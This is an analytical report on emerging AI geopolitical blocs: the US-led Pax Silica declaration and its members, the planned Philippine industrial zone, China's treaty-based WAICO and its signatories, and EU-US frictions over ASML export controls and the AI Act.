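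The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Its signatories "encourage efforts" to work together on eight layers of the supply chain, from energy and mineral refining to frontier models. They agree that coordination is essential to protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity, an obvious reference to China, which the text never names. They also consider it important to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" leaves each government with its own export controls.

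The main benefit for members is in one sentence of the declaration, which says the signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment reads this as a reversal of the Biden administration's tiers, and noted in March that no licensing requirements had come with it. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or promise anyone a quantity of chips. It sets up no fund, secretariat or procedure for disputes, and doesn't forbid members from joining another group. It also doesn't cover testing AI models or reporting accidents. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding two days after signing it.

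Money could make up for some of this, but little is visible so far. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put 250 million dollars into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped to attract private and sovereign-wealth investors. That is less than a thousandth of what the big American cloud companies spent on infrastructure in 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish whether Congress had appropriated the money or whether the department had spent any of it. The department also offered up to 50 million dollars for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the programme's public listing showed total funding of zero.

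### Why Taiwan hasn't signed

A chip alliance without Taiwan looks very odd. Taiwanese officials attended the December summit, but as guests.

The reason is almost certainly diplomatic. China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects when other governments treat it as a state. Of the 26 signatories, only Paraguay has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. If Taiwan signed as an equal, the other governments would have to defend that to Beijing, and some of them joined partly because joining seemed to require little of them. The United States got around this by dealing with Taiwan separately. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a joint statement on the Pax Silica Declaration in which the two sides agreed to promote prosperity, economic security and technological progress together.

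Taiwan's absence has little effect on the United States' ability to keep chips from China, because American export law already covers the chips made in Taiwan.

The group could matter much more in an emergency. If a war or blockade stopped shipments from Taiwan, the other countries would suddenly have to decide who got the remaining chips. Because the group was set up to secure supply chains, it would be the natural place to agree on this in advance. But the declaration has no arrangement for sharing scarce chips, and Taiwan, which is most at risk, isn't a full participant in the discussions.

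### The ten who signed again

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new document, which Tulsa Today printed in full, mostly defines two things that the first declaration mentioned without explaining.

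The first is sensitive technology, meaning goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. A technology counts as sensitive if its theft or transfer to hostile actors would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if its misuse could pose a significant security risk. The second is critical infrastructure, meaning the physical and digital systems the supply chains depend on, such as ports, communications networks, energy systems and logistics platforms. Disrupting these systems counts as a harm, and so does exposing the data that flows through them.

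The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor". They also resolved to set up working groups, and proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The text uses the American administration's term "super intelligence" throughout, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. The ten governments couldn't agree on a name for the technology, so they probably didn't agree on much about how to control it. The definitions don't list products, so each government still decides which products they cover. The definitions could become useful if members write them into their rules on exports or foreign investment.

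VOA reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded by opposing dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups. She spoke a few days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where AI was on the agenda.

Six of the ten signatories are Indo-Pacific countries, if the United States counts as one. The other four are Britain, Israel and two Gulf states. The ten are the first ten countries in the table above, those that had signed by the end of February, and that early signing explains the inner group better than geography or industry does. A list based on what countries supply, such as Gulf energy and money or Asian factories, would have included the Netherlands for its EUV machines. One based on geography would have included the Philippines, where the first Pax Silica industrial zone is planned.

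In early March, when those ten countries were the only members of Pax Silica, *AI's new Cold War* (Patel, Whitford and colleagues, 2026) reasonably described an emerging "trans-Pacific tech bloc". Of the sixteen countries that have signed since then, only the Philippines is in the Indo-Pacific as people normally use the term. Pax Silica now has nine European members and seven from the Indo-Pacific.

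### The planned zone in the Philippines

The Philippines signed the declaration in April 2026. It wants membership to bring a 4,000-acre (about 1,620-hectare) industrial zone at New Clark City, north of Manila, that would make advanced electronics and process inputs for the AI supply chain. The zone needs a separate framework agreement with the United States. The two governments still had not signed this agreement in mid-November, as *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports, though the Philippine Board of Investments expected them to do so before the end of the year. Some news stories therefore describe the country as a member and others as about to join.

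The argument over whose law would apply began in May. Helberg had promoted the zone as a way to combine the predictability of American common law with the Philippines' industrial advantages. On 18 May, during his visit to the site, the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the land, Joshua Bingcang, said Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippines had refused both.

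A week later Helberg denied seeking diplomatic immunity and said his earlier remarks had been taken out of context. He said the American aim was to give investors legal certainty. A State Department spokesperson then declined to explain why the two governments' versions differed. Helberg's denial was much clearer about immunity than about whose courts and contract law would apply. That may be the harder question, because investors often want foreign law in their contracts, but few governments would accept it for a whole district.

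Opposition has grown over the year. Farmers' and fishers' groups objected in April to the conversion of farmland and coast, and protesters marched in Manila on Independence Day in June. Head Topics' *SCRAP Pax Silica Coalition Opposes US-Led Tech Initiative in Manila* describes a petition by more than 500 college deans, faculty representatives and union leaders. The signatories object that neither government has published a draft of the agreement. They also object that Bingcang's agency has told an indigenous Aeta community in Capas to leave its ancestral land by December 2026. Ramon Guillermo, one of the campaign's leaders, argued that the country's resources would go into technology that wouldn't directly benefit Filipinos.

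More protests took place in November around the summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which Trump attended. Kapatid, a group that supports political prisoners, said mass arrests raised the number of political prisoners from 551 to 857 in one day.

The Philippine government responds that foreign companies would help the country move from raw materials and simple assembly into better-paid work. Ceferino Rodolfo, a trade official, said the companies would have to cover the social costs they caused. Nobody can judge either promise until the terms are public. The community in Capas already has a date by which it must leave, even though the zone has no signed agreement.

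The dedicated zone that the Philippines gets from signing seems to be a bilateral benefit. Manila and Washington are negotiating the terms that matter, on land, law and investment, and Japan and Australia have no vote on them. Simanjuntak thinks signing made sense for the Philippines because ordinary bilateral deals can't offer such a zone, but membership may only have helped the country get one sooner.

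### How solid is Pax Silica?

Pax Silica doesn't bind its members, and joining it didn't resolve the Dutch government's disagreement with the United States over the most important chokepoint in the supply chain. Gore-Langton reports that in the week Sjoerdsma signed, the Netherlands was lobbying Washington against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China.

Countries that aren't members also lose little. Membership didn't protect anyone from the June cut-off of Anthropic's models, after which India asked Washington for reassurance that it wouldn't happen again, according to Simanjuntak. Membership didn't keep Singapore off the November list of countries facing extra chip licensing either. Taiwan isn't a member, but it has most of what it needs from the United States.

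Members also don't have to avoid China. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, discussed working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, as The Standard reports. These contacts may well be good for safety, but members of a closed bloc wouldn't have them.

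Pax Silica does not yet meet any of the three tests of a solid bloc, which probably helps explain its growth. When it began, Durante, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Fortune that expansion would depend on concrete mechanisms such as financing, standards or coordinated procurement. Membership has nearly quadrupled with hardly any of these in place. Because members receive little, there is no reason to limit their number, and governments can please Washington by joining while giving up almost nothing. Durante also thought that a small founding group would find it easier to coordinate on sensitive matters, which is consistent with the return to ten countries in San Francisco.

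The older export controls on chips are still the firmest part of the Indo-Pacific arrangement, and they would continue if Pax Silica ended. Bean acknowledges the criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding and unfocused but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Bean could be right if the working groups produce a common list of controlled technologies, or if members get guaranteed access that outsiders don't have.

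### The Quad and ASEAN

Two older groups could in principle give the region an AI bloc. The Quad, a partnership between the United States, Japan, Australia and India, is small and entirely Indo-Pacific, and all four members signed the San Francisco Declaration. It also has a Critical Minerals Initiative, which Farwa Aamer of the Asia Society Policy Institute has proposed linking to Pax Silica. This makes sense because minerals are the region's weakest area. As a chip alliance, though, the Quad lacks Taiwan's foundries and the two South Korean memory makers. It could more easily become a minerals group within Pax Silica than an alternative to it.

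ASEAN countries are harder to place in a bloc. Only Singapore and the Philippines have signed the Pax Silica declaration. Malaysia and Cambodia instead signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia did so in February 2026. All three agreements cover critical minerals and, unlike Pax Silica, are binding. Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam have also joined WAICO. Simanjuntak calls this hedging, and argues that bilateral deals bring much the same investment and market access as Pax Silica without publicly siding with Washington.

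Even the two that signed, the Philippines and Singapore, had different reasons. In a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, 76.8 percent of Filipino respondents said they would choose the United States over China if forced to pick. In Singapore, 66.3 percent would choose China, up from 47.1 percent a year earlier. The survey mostly reaches people in government, business, research and the media, so it's a better guide to elite opinion than to public opinion. Singapore trades heavily with China but also lets American forces use its air and naval bases, so a non-binding signature is an easy way for it to keep the US government content.

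ASEAN might do better by bargaining as a group. Simanjuntak suggests that its members could jointly demand mineral processing plants rather than just mines, technology transfers, and notice before Washington cuts off access to a model. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a regional agreement on digital trade, could give them common standards to negotiate from. ASEAN finished negotiating it in May 2026 and planned to sign it in November, but several members had already made their own deals on minerals.

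Simanjuntak thinks joint bargaining is unlikely, in large part because of how minerals are distributed. Indonesia and the Philippines produce most of ASEAN's critical minerals, so the two countries that would most strengthen a joint negotiation are also the ones that can do best alone. Indonesia already has its trade agreement, and the Philippines is negotiating over its zone.

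## Is there a bloc centred on China?

One name for a possible Chinese-led AI bloc is the "Sinosphere". The word usually means the East Asian societies that Chinese culture shaped most deeply: China, Taiwan, Japan, Korea and Vietnam. For centuries educated people in Japan, Korea and Vietnam wrote in classical Chinese, and rulers there borrowed Chinese law and Confucian ideas about government.

Of China's cultural neighbours, only Vietnam has signed up with Beijing. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and Taiwan has its own AI statement with the United States. An AI bloc of all these societies, including China, would be formidable because it would combine Taiwan's foundries, South Korea's memory chips, Japan's wafers, and China's refineries and models. It would lack little except Dutch EUV machines and American chip designs.

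A Chinese-centred bloc would therefore need a basis other than culture. The countries that have joined WAICO range from Belarus to Brazil. Many of them borrow from China or buy its infrastructure, and many already belong to political groups that China helped to found.

### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, that AI was becoming a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

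Vladimir Putin backed the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). But before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Twenty-nine countries signed that day, though Kazakhstan's AI ministry had described a project of up to 50 states, as Kazinform's *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports.

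Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), gives WAICO's aims as promoting international cooperation on AI and steering it in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is also supposed to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. Both descriptions are accurate. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, but WAICO doesn't answer to the UN.

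Signing a treaty doesn't usually bind a country until its government has also approved the text at home. China's legislature approved the agreement in early November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to do so. Russia's government followed with a decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives the same date for the agreement itself, which is probably a confusion between the treaty and the decree. In November WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

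### Who has signed

The Russian news site 360.ru lists all 29 founders in *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*, but does not specify which of the two Congos it means. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to an official notice reproduced in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
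|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

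That makes 37 countries. EconoTimes and Klerk.ru both put the total at 38 in November, but it isn't clear which country is the 38th. Reports conflict on whether Singapore has joined. In October its government was still considering whether to join, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Singapore isn't among the 37, so it could be a member now only if it is the 38th.

The list includes no EU member, no G7 country and no country that controls a chokepoint in chipmaking. China is the only signatory with a leading frontier developer. Some other signatories supply raw materials, such as Indonesia's nickel and copper, and Russia has its own language models. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, told Interfax that membership would help Russia sell its AI abroad.

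WAICO is surprisingly strong in Southeast Asia. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed, compared with two that belong to Pax Silica. Three of the seven also have binding trade agreements with the United States, so signing doesn't mean a country has sided with China.

Western governments are absent from WAICO, but several joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier. Britain, Germany, France and Australia were among the bank's 57 founding members, even though the United States had discouraged its allies from joining. Unlike WAICO so far, the bank had money to lend and contracts to award.

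### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS

WAICO's membership overlaps most with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that China and Russia lead. Nine of the SCO's ten members have signed, all except India, which belongs to Pax Silica.

The SCO's leaders have adopted a statement on AI, excerpted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They want to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, and to use the SCO Interbank Consortium, a network of the members' banks, to support AI projects. Governments would contribute voluntarily, and the leaders insist on respect for national sovereignty, so a member could endorse all of this without changing anything it does.

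BRICS began as a group of large emerging economies (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and has since expanded to ten members, not counting Saudi Arabia, whose membership is ambiguous. Seven of the ten are known to have signed the WAICO agreement, while India, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt are not known to have done so. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, which is also China's official position.

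Both groups decide by consensus, so India could block any attempt to use either of them against Pax Silica. WAICO may appeal to Beijing partly because it brings together most of the same governments without India.

### What WAICO can do

An opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah says that members have to be sovereign states. China doesn't ask what kind of government a country has or whether it's a reliable partner, whereas Pax Silica is explicitly for "trusted" partners. The rule still excludes Taiwan, which China doesn't recognise as a state, so Taiwan isn't a full member of either group.

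The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of post-Soviet states, lists three main functions for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making sure that different AI systems can work together, and supporting open-source development. Klerk.ru adds joint research and education, and help for members that want to align their national strategies. All of this would be for civilian purposes only, according to the Kazakh ministry's description of the draft. If the final text keeps that limit, WAICO's work will exclude military AI, where a lack of trust between the two sides could be most dangerous.

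These functions involve advising and coordinating, and none requires the power to compel anyone. After the founding, Daily Sabah found no budget mechanism, no clear list of projects and no standards that would replace members' own laws.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the agreement gives WAICO's legal status and aims but not its voting rules or governing organs, which matter a lot when one member is so much stronger than the rest. If each country had one vote, 37 smaller states could outvote China on a standard, but China would probably dominate if votes depended on contributions. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, for example, China holds slightly more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need three-quarters.

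Xi Jinping made China's concrete offers in a speech at the World AI Conference the day after the signing. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. The Indian news agency IANS lists his other promises, including a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries and AI application centres that China would run with ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* adds the SCO as a partner. The conference also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

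The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year. Even if only the 37 other signatories could use them, each would get about 27. Xi offered the places to developing countries in general, whether or not they join WAICO. The regional centres aren't tied to WAICO membership either. If each centre serves its whole partner group, members of Pax Silica would benefit too: the Philippines and Singapore through ASEAN, India through BRICS, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates through the Arab League.

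### Cables, clouds and loans

China's material ties with these countries are much older than WAICO. The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. It dates from 2015 and includes undersea cables, mobile networks, data centres and city surveillance systems. In 2017 Xi said it should cover AI and cloud computing. Chinese state banks often lend the money, and companies such as Huawei and ZTE do the work.

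A project like this ties the buyer to the supplier long after it is finished, even if no contract forbids the buyer to leave. The buyer needs spare parts, software updates and engineers who know the equipment. When the network has to grow, buying more from the same company is usually cheaper than replacing what is already there.

The cloud zones are the part of this network most directly useful for AI. A cloud zone is a data centre, or several close together, that a provider runs as one unit. The 2025 study that Weymouth cites found 97 Chinese zones in 37 partner countries. A ministry can rent computing power in one to run a Chinese model without buying chips. But the number of zones doesn't show how many AI chips they contain, and a zone that mostly stores files and hosts websites would be of little use for running large models.

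AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, found that China had provided official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to Business Standard. This is better evidence of how far Chinese finance reaches than of how much AI it has paid for, because "enable" is a broad word and a count of countries doesn't measure the amounts involved.

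The AidData figures also show that China doesn't reserve this money for WAICO's members. Apart from China, WAICO has at most 37 signatories, so at least 40 of the 77 countries that received money are outside it. Among the largest recipients named by Business Standard, Zambia, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya have signed the WAICO agreement, but Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh are not among the known signatories. Most of this lending presumably came before WAICO existed, so the pattern could change if China favours members in new loans.

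### Beijing's argument and its critics

China presents WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South" and said that AI should be a symphony, not one country's solo performance. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Business Standard that "AI should not be owned by major countries" and that China and the United States should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

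There is good evidence that most of the world has little say over AI. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Guterres said in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. WAICO has brought in only some of the excluded countries. Even if all 37 of China's partners came from those 118, 81 would still be outside. But any of them can apply to join WAICO, which isn't true of the G7.

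The Chinese case also includes an argument against export controls. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue that the controls haven't effectively stopped AI from spreading and may erode the technological lead of the countries that impose them. They also think a zero-sum attitude makes governments less willing and able to deal with cross-border risks. They propose a safety framework centred on the UN. The contributors include Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and academics from Britain and Germany, so this is not purely a government view.

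They are partly right about the controls, which have left China short of compute but haven't kept its best models far behind. The claim that rivalry discourages cooperation is more plausible, though it applies to China's own restrictions on minerals too.

Critics think the language of sharing hides an attempt to spread Chinese standards. IANS describes WAICO as a way to consolidate China's lead in digital infrastructure, and says its approach to AI ethics follows Chinese standards. Analysts interviewed by Reuters and cited by Financial Express expect China to use WAICO to set rules for AI as well as sell it. IANS also reports a view that WAICO is less transparent than Pax Silica. That criticism, from August, is weaker now that Russia's foreign ministry has published the founding agreement.

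Technical standards, which settle details such as how systems exchange data or which tests a product must pass, can make countries dependent on certain suppliers without banning any others. If WAICO's members adopt formats that already suit Huawei or Alibaba, other companies will have to rebuild their products to sell in those countries. Some won't bother, and buyers will have fewer alternatives. But WAICO also says it aims to make different systems work together. If it succeeds, a ministry could replace a Chinese component with a French or American one more easily than it can today. WAICO has not yet adopted any standards, so critics who charge that it spreads Chinese ones are making a prediction. The danger they describe depends on who drafts the standards and how open they are.

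Dependence on Chinese models is easier to exaggerate, because Beijing can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Daily Sabah's article argues that such models still tie countries to China through the tools and skills that develop around them. This seems right, but a national mobile network takes much longer to replace than a model, so the Digital Silk Road probably creates more dependence than the models do.

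China also has a practical reason to be so welcoming. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Business Standard that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a strong network of allies. This gives what Chan calls "swing countries" some bargaining power. It also suggests that China might become more selective if it had enough partners, though its offer can still be sincere.

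### Does WAICO hold its members?

WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica because it is based on a binding treaty, but joining it hasn't required countries to accept common standards or change their laws.

Countries outside WAICO also lose very little. They can download the same Chinese models, borrow from the same banks and apply for the same training places. In September, Humain, the Saudi company that buys Nvidia's chips under American security conditions, launched a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model, although Saudi Arabia isn't among WAICO's known signatories. Even in Japan, one of Washington's closest partners, the political scientist Takahiro Tsuchiya expects Chinese models to be acceptable for lower-risk uses. The only benefit clearly reserved for WAICO's members is a say in its decisions, so it barely counts as a bloc.

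Members are also free to deal with the United States. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica, and others have made separate arrangements with Washington. Pakistan works with China on AI and the digital economy but has also signed a $500 million rare-earths partnership with the United States. Huawei trains some Kenyan officials, but Kenya also holds a formal dialogue on AI with the United States and is the site of a data-centre project by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. According to Daily Sabah's article, a country can sell minerals to one power and buy its networks from the other because the two deals involve different layers of the supply chain and so don't compete.

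China's AI ties are therefore mostly separate relationships with each partner, and these would survive if WAICO closed. The partners have few AI ties to one another. Zambia and Belarus, for example, have both signed the agreement but don't depend on each other for anything important in AI.

China could turn this into a real bloc fairly quickly, because it controls things that other countries can't easily get elsewhere. It could guarantee gallium and rare earths to WAICO's members while everyone else waits for an export licence. Xi's promises in July did not include this. China could also give members preferential access to Chinese models. That would be worth little today because the models are free to download, but it would become more valuable if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. A government that had built its public services on Kimi or GLM could keep the version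 it had, but it would need Beijing's goodwill to get the next one.

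## Could Europe and North America form a transatlantic AI bloc?

A transatlantic AI bloc would combine American models and cloud services with Dutch lithography machines, Europe's manufacturers and its large, closely regulated market. Each side has something the other wants. American developers make most of the best models, but American chip designers depend on machines from ASML, which buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. Canada would add developers such as Cohere, though so far it has taken part in Pax Silica only as an observer. The two sides could probably agree about supplies, but they disagree about rules, especially about who should make them.

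### Earlier attempts

In 2021 the EU and the United States set up a Trade and Technology Council to settle such disagreements early. The two sides produced a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and a system for warning each other of chip shortages, but no binding rules. Their ministers last met in April 2024. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) counts the council as a failure "after reams of meetings". ITIF criticizes EU technology rules, but even the council's best-known success, coordinating export controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, had little to do with AI.

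The G7's Hiroshima process of 2023 gave AI developers a voluntary code of conduct. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further with a binding treaty on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. But each government may decide how to apply the treaty to private companies, so it does little to bring American and European rules closer. Neither arrangement gave members chips or models that outsiders couldn't get.

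### The EU joins Pax Silica, with conditions

Sweden and Finland had already signed the Pax Silica declaration when EU governments debated whether the European Commission, the EU's executive, should sign for all 27 members. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe but denied being the only government holding up the decision.

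Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* gives the terms that settled the argument. Joining Pax Silica leaves the EU's export controls, its screening of foreign investment and its freedom to regulate unchanged. The Commission must regularly ask national governments for guidance, because some of them feared that the US would try to divide them. Their ambassadors approved the plan on 3 June 2026 without discussion. Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official then travelled to Washington to sign on 23 June. Germany signed the same day.

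Above all, the Commission wanted chips from Washington. It joined on the understanding that a joint statement of August 2025 guarantees the EU's access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask the United States to confirm that no export restrictions would apply. Under the same trade deal, the EU is due to buy at least 40 billion dollars' worth of American AI chips. The Pax Silica declaration doesn't contain a firm guarantee of access, which would be valuable because the Biden administration's rule had put only ten EU members in its top tier. Neither the EU nor any of its members was among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in November.

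The new members and the United States also seem to expect different things. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) predicts more financing for AI and more Dutch jobs. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes a statement in which Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, welcomed "More power to private industry". Earlier the same month, the Commission had adopted a "technological sovereignty" package intended partly to make Europe less dependent on American companies.

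### Who decides what ASML may sell?

When the Dutch government signed, it was lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both American parties proposed in April 2026. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it extended the ban to the best machines of the previous type, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* explains that the MATCH Act would cover most of the remaining DUV machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies for several months, and then the administration would have to impose the controls on the allies' companies itself.

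Supporters of the bill point out that China already makes heavy use of DUV machines. By one estimate Chinese factories have at least 340 of them, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and the chipmaker SMIC uses them to make AI processors for Huawei. In April the House Select Committee on China warned in *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced systems to China by the end of the year.

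Opponents of a ban argue partly that the older machines aren't very good at making advanced chips. Only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent, and the process may have reached its limit. China also uses the same machines to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, so a ban would tighten supplies of those too. It would also push customers towards ASML's Chinese rivals. Local companies' share of China's market for chipmaking tools has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

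Both sides may be right, over different periods. The bill would probably slow China's production of AI chips for some years but strengthen Chinese toolmakers in the longer run. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive should give more weight to the slowdown.

The Dutch have money at stake, since China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but they mostly object to the US bill on grounds of sovereignty. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). France and Germany had disagreed over Pax Silica, but the bill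 has brought them together. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU shares the American aim of preventing misuse of the technology, but that allies should agree on controls together.

European lobbying has achieved little so far. The White House told Brussels that the bill was Congress's idea, according to a European official cited in Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. In early December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports one concession. An earlier version banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one would allow it with American permission.

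The bill isn't law yet. If it passes, Washington will need Dutch consent much less, and that need was the main reason for a bloc at this chokepoint. The Netherlands could in theory retaliate by withholding EUV machines, which American chipmakers can't buy elsewhere. But that would hurt ASML's own customers, in a country the Netherlands relies on for its defence.

### European rules and American trade barriers

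The EU's strength is its market, because foreign companies must follow the AI Act to sell there. A company that has to change its product for Europe often finds it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two. European rules can therefore spread without a treaty, a process the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. This process could help build a bloc if other governments copied the Act and accepted each other's approvals. American companies would then face one set of rules across a larger area and have more reason to follow them.

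Washington treats such rules as trade barriers. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, reports that the US Trade Representative's annual list of trade barriers includes the AI Act in 2026 for the second year running, along with AI rules in five other jurisdictions. ITIF wants the government to prepare a Section 301 investigation of another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among the largest technology platforms. Section 301 is an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In November the administration used it to propose new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU. That case is about industrial overcapacity, but it makes a threat over digital rules more believable. ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) reports that the United States has promised to keep to an overall tariff ceiling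 of 15 percent on European goods.

American critics of the AI Act have a fair complaint, since the leading AI companies are mostly American and had no vote on it. The Dutch could say the same of the MATCH Act. Each government objects when the other's law reaches companies in its territory, but the American law is harder to escape. An American developer can avoid the AI Act by staying out of Europe, though it would lose its customers there. ASML can't avoid American export law by giving up its American customers, because its machines contain American technology.

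The EU has meanwhile postponed part of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The table is based on Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the European Commission's *AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
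| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | December 2026 | new |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
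| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The law's official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up the authorities they needed. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause.

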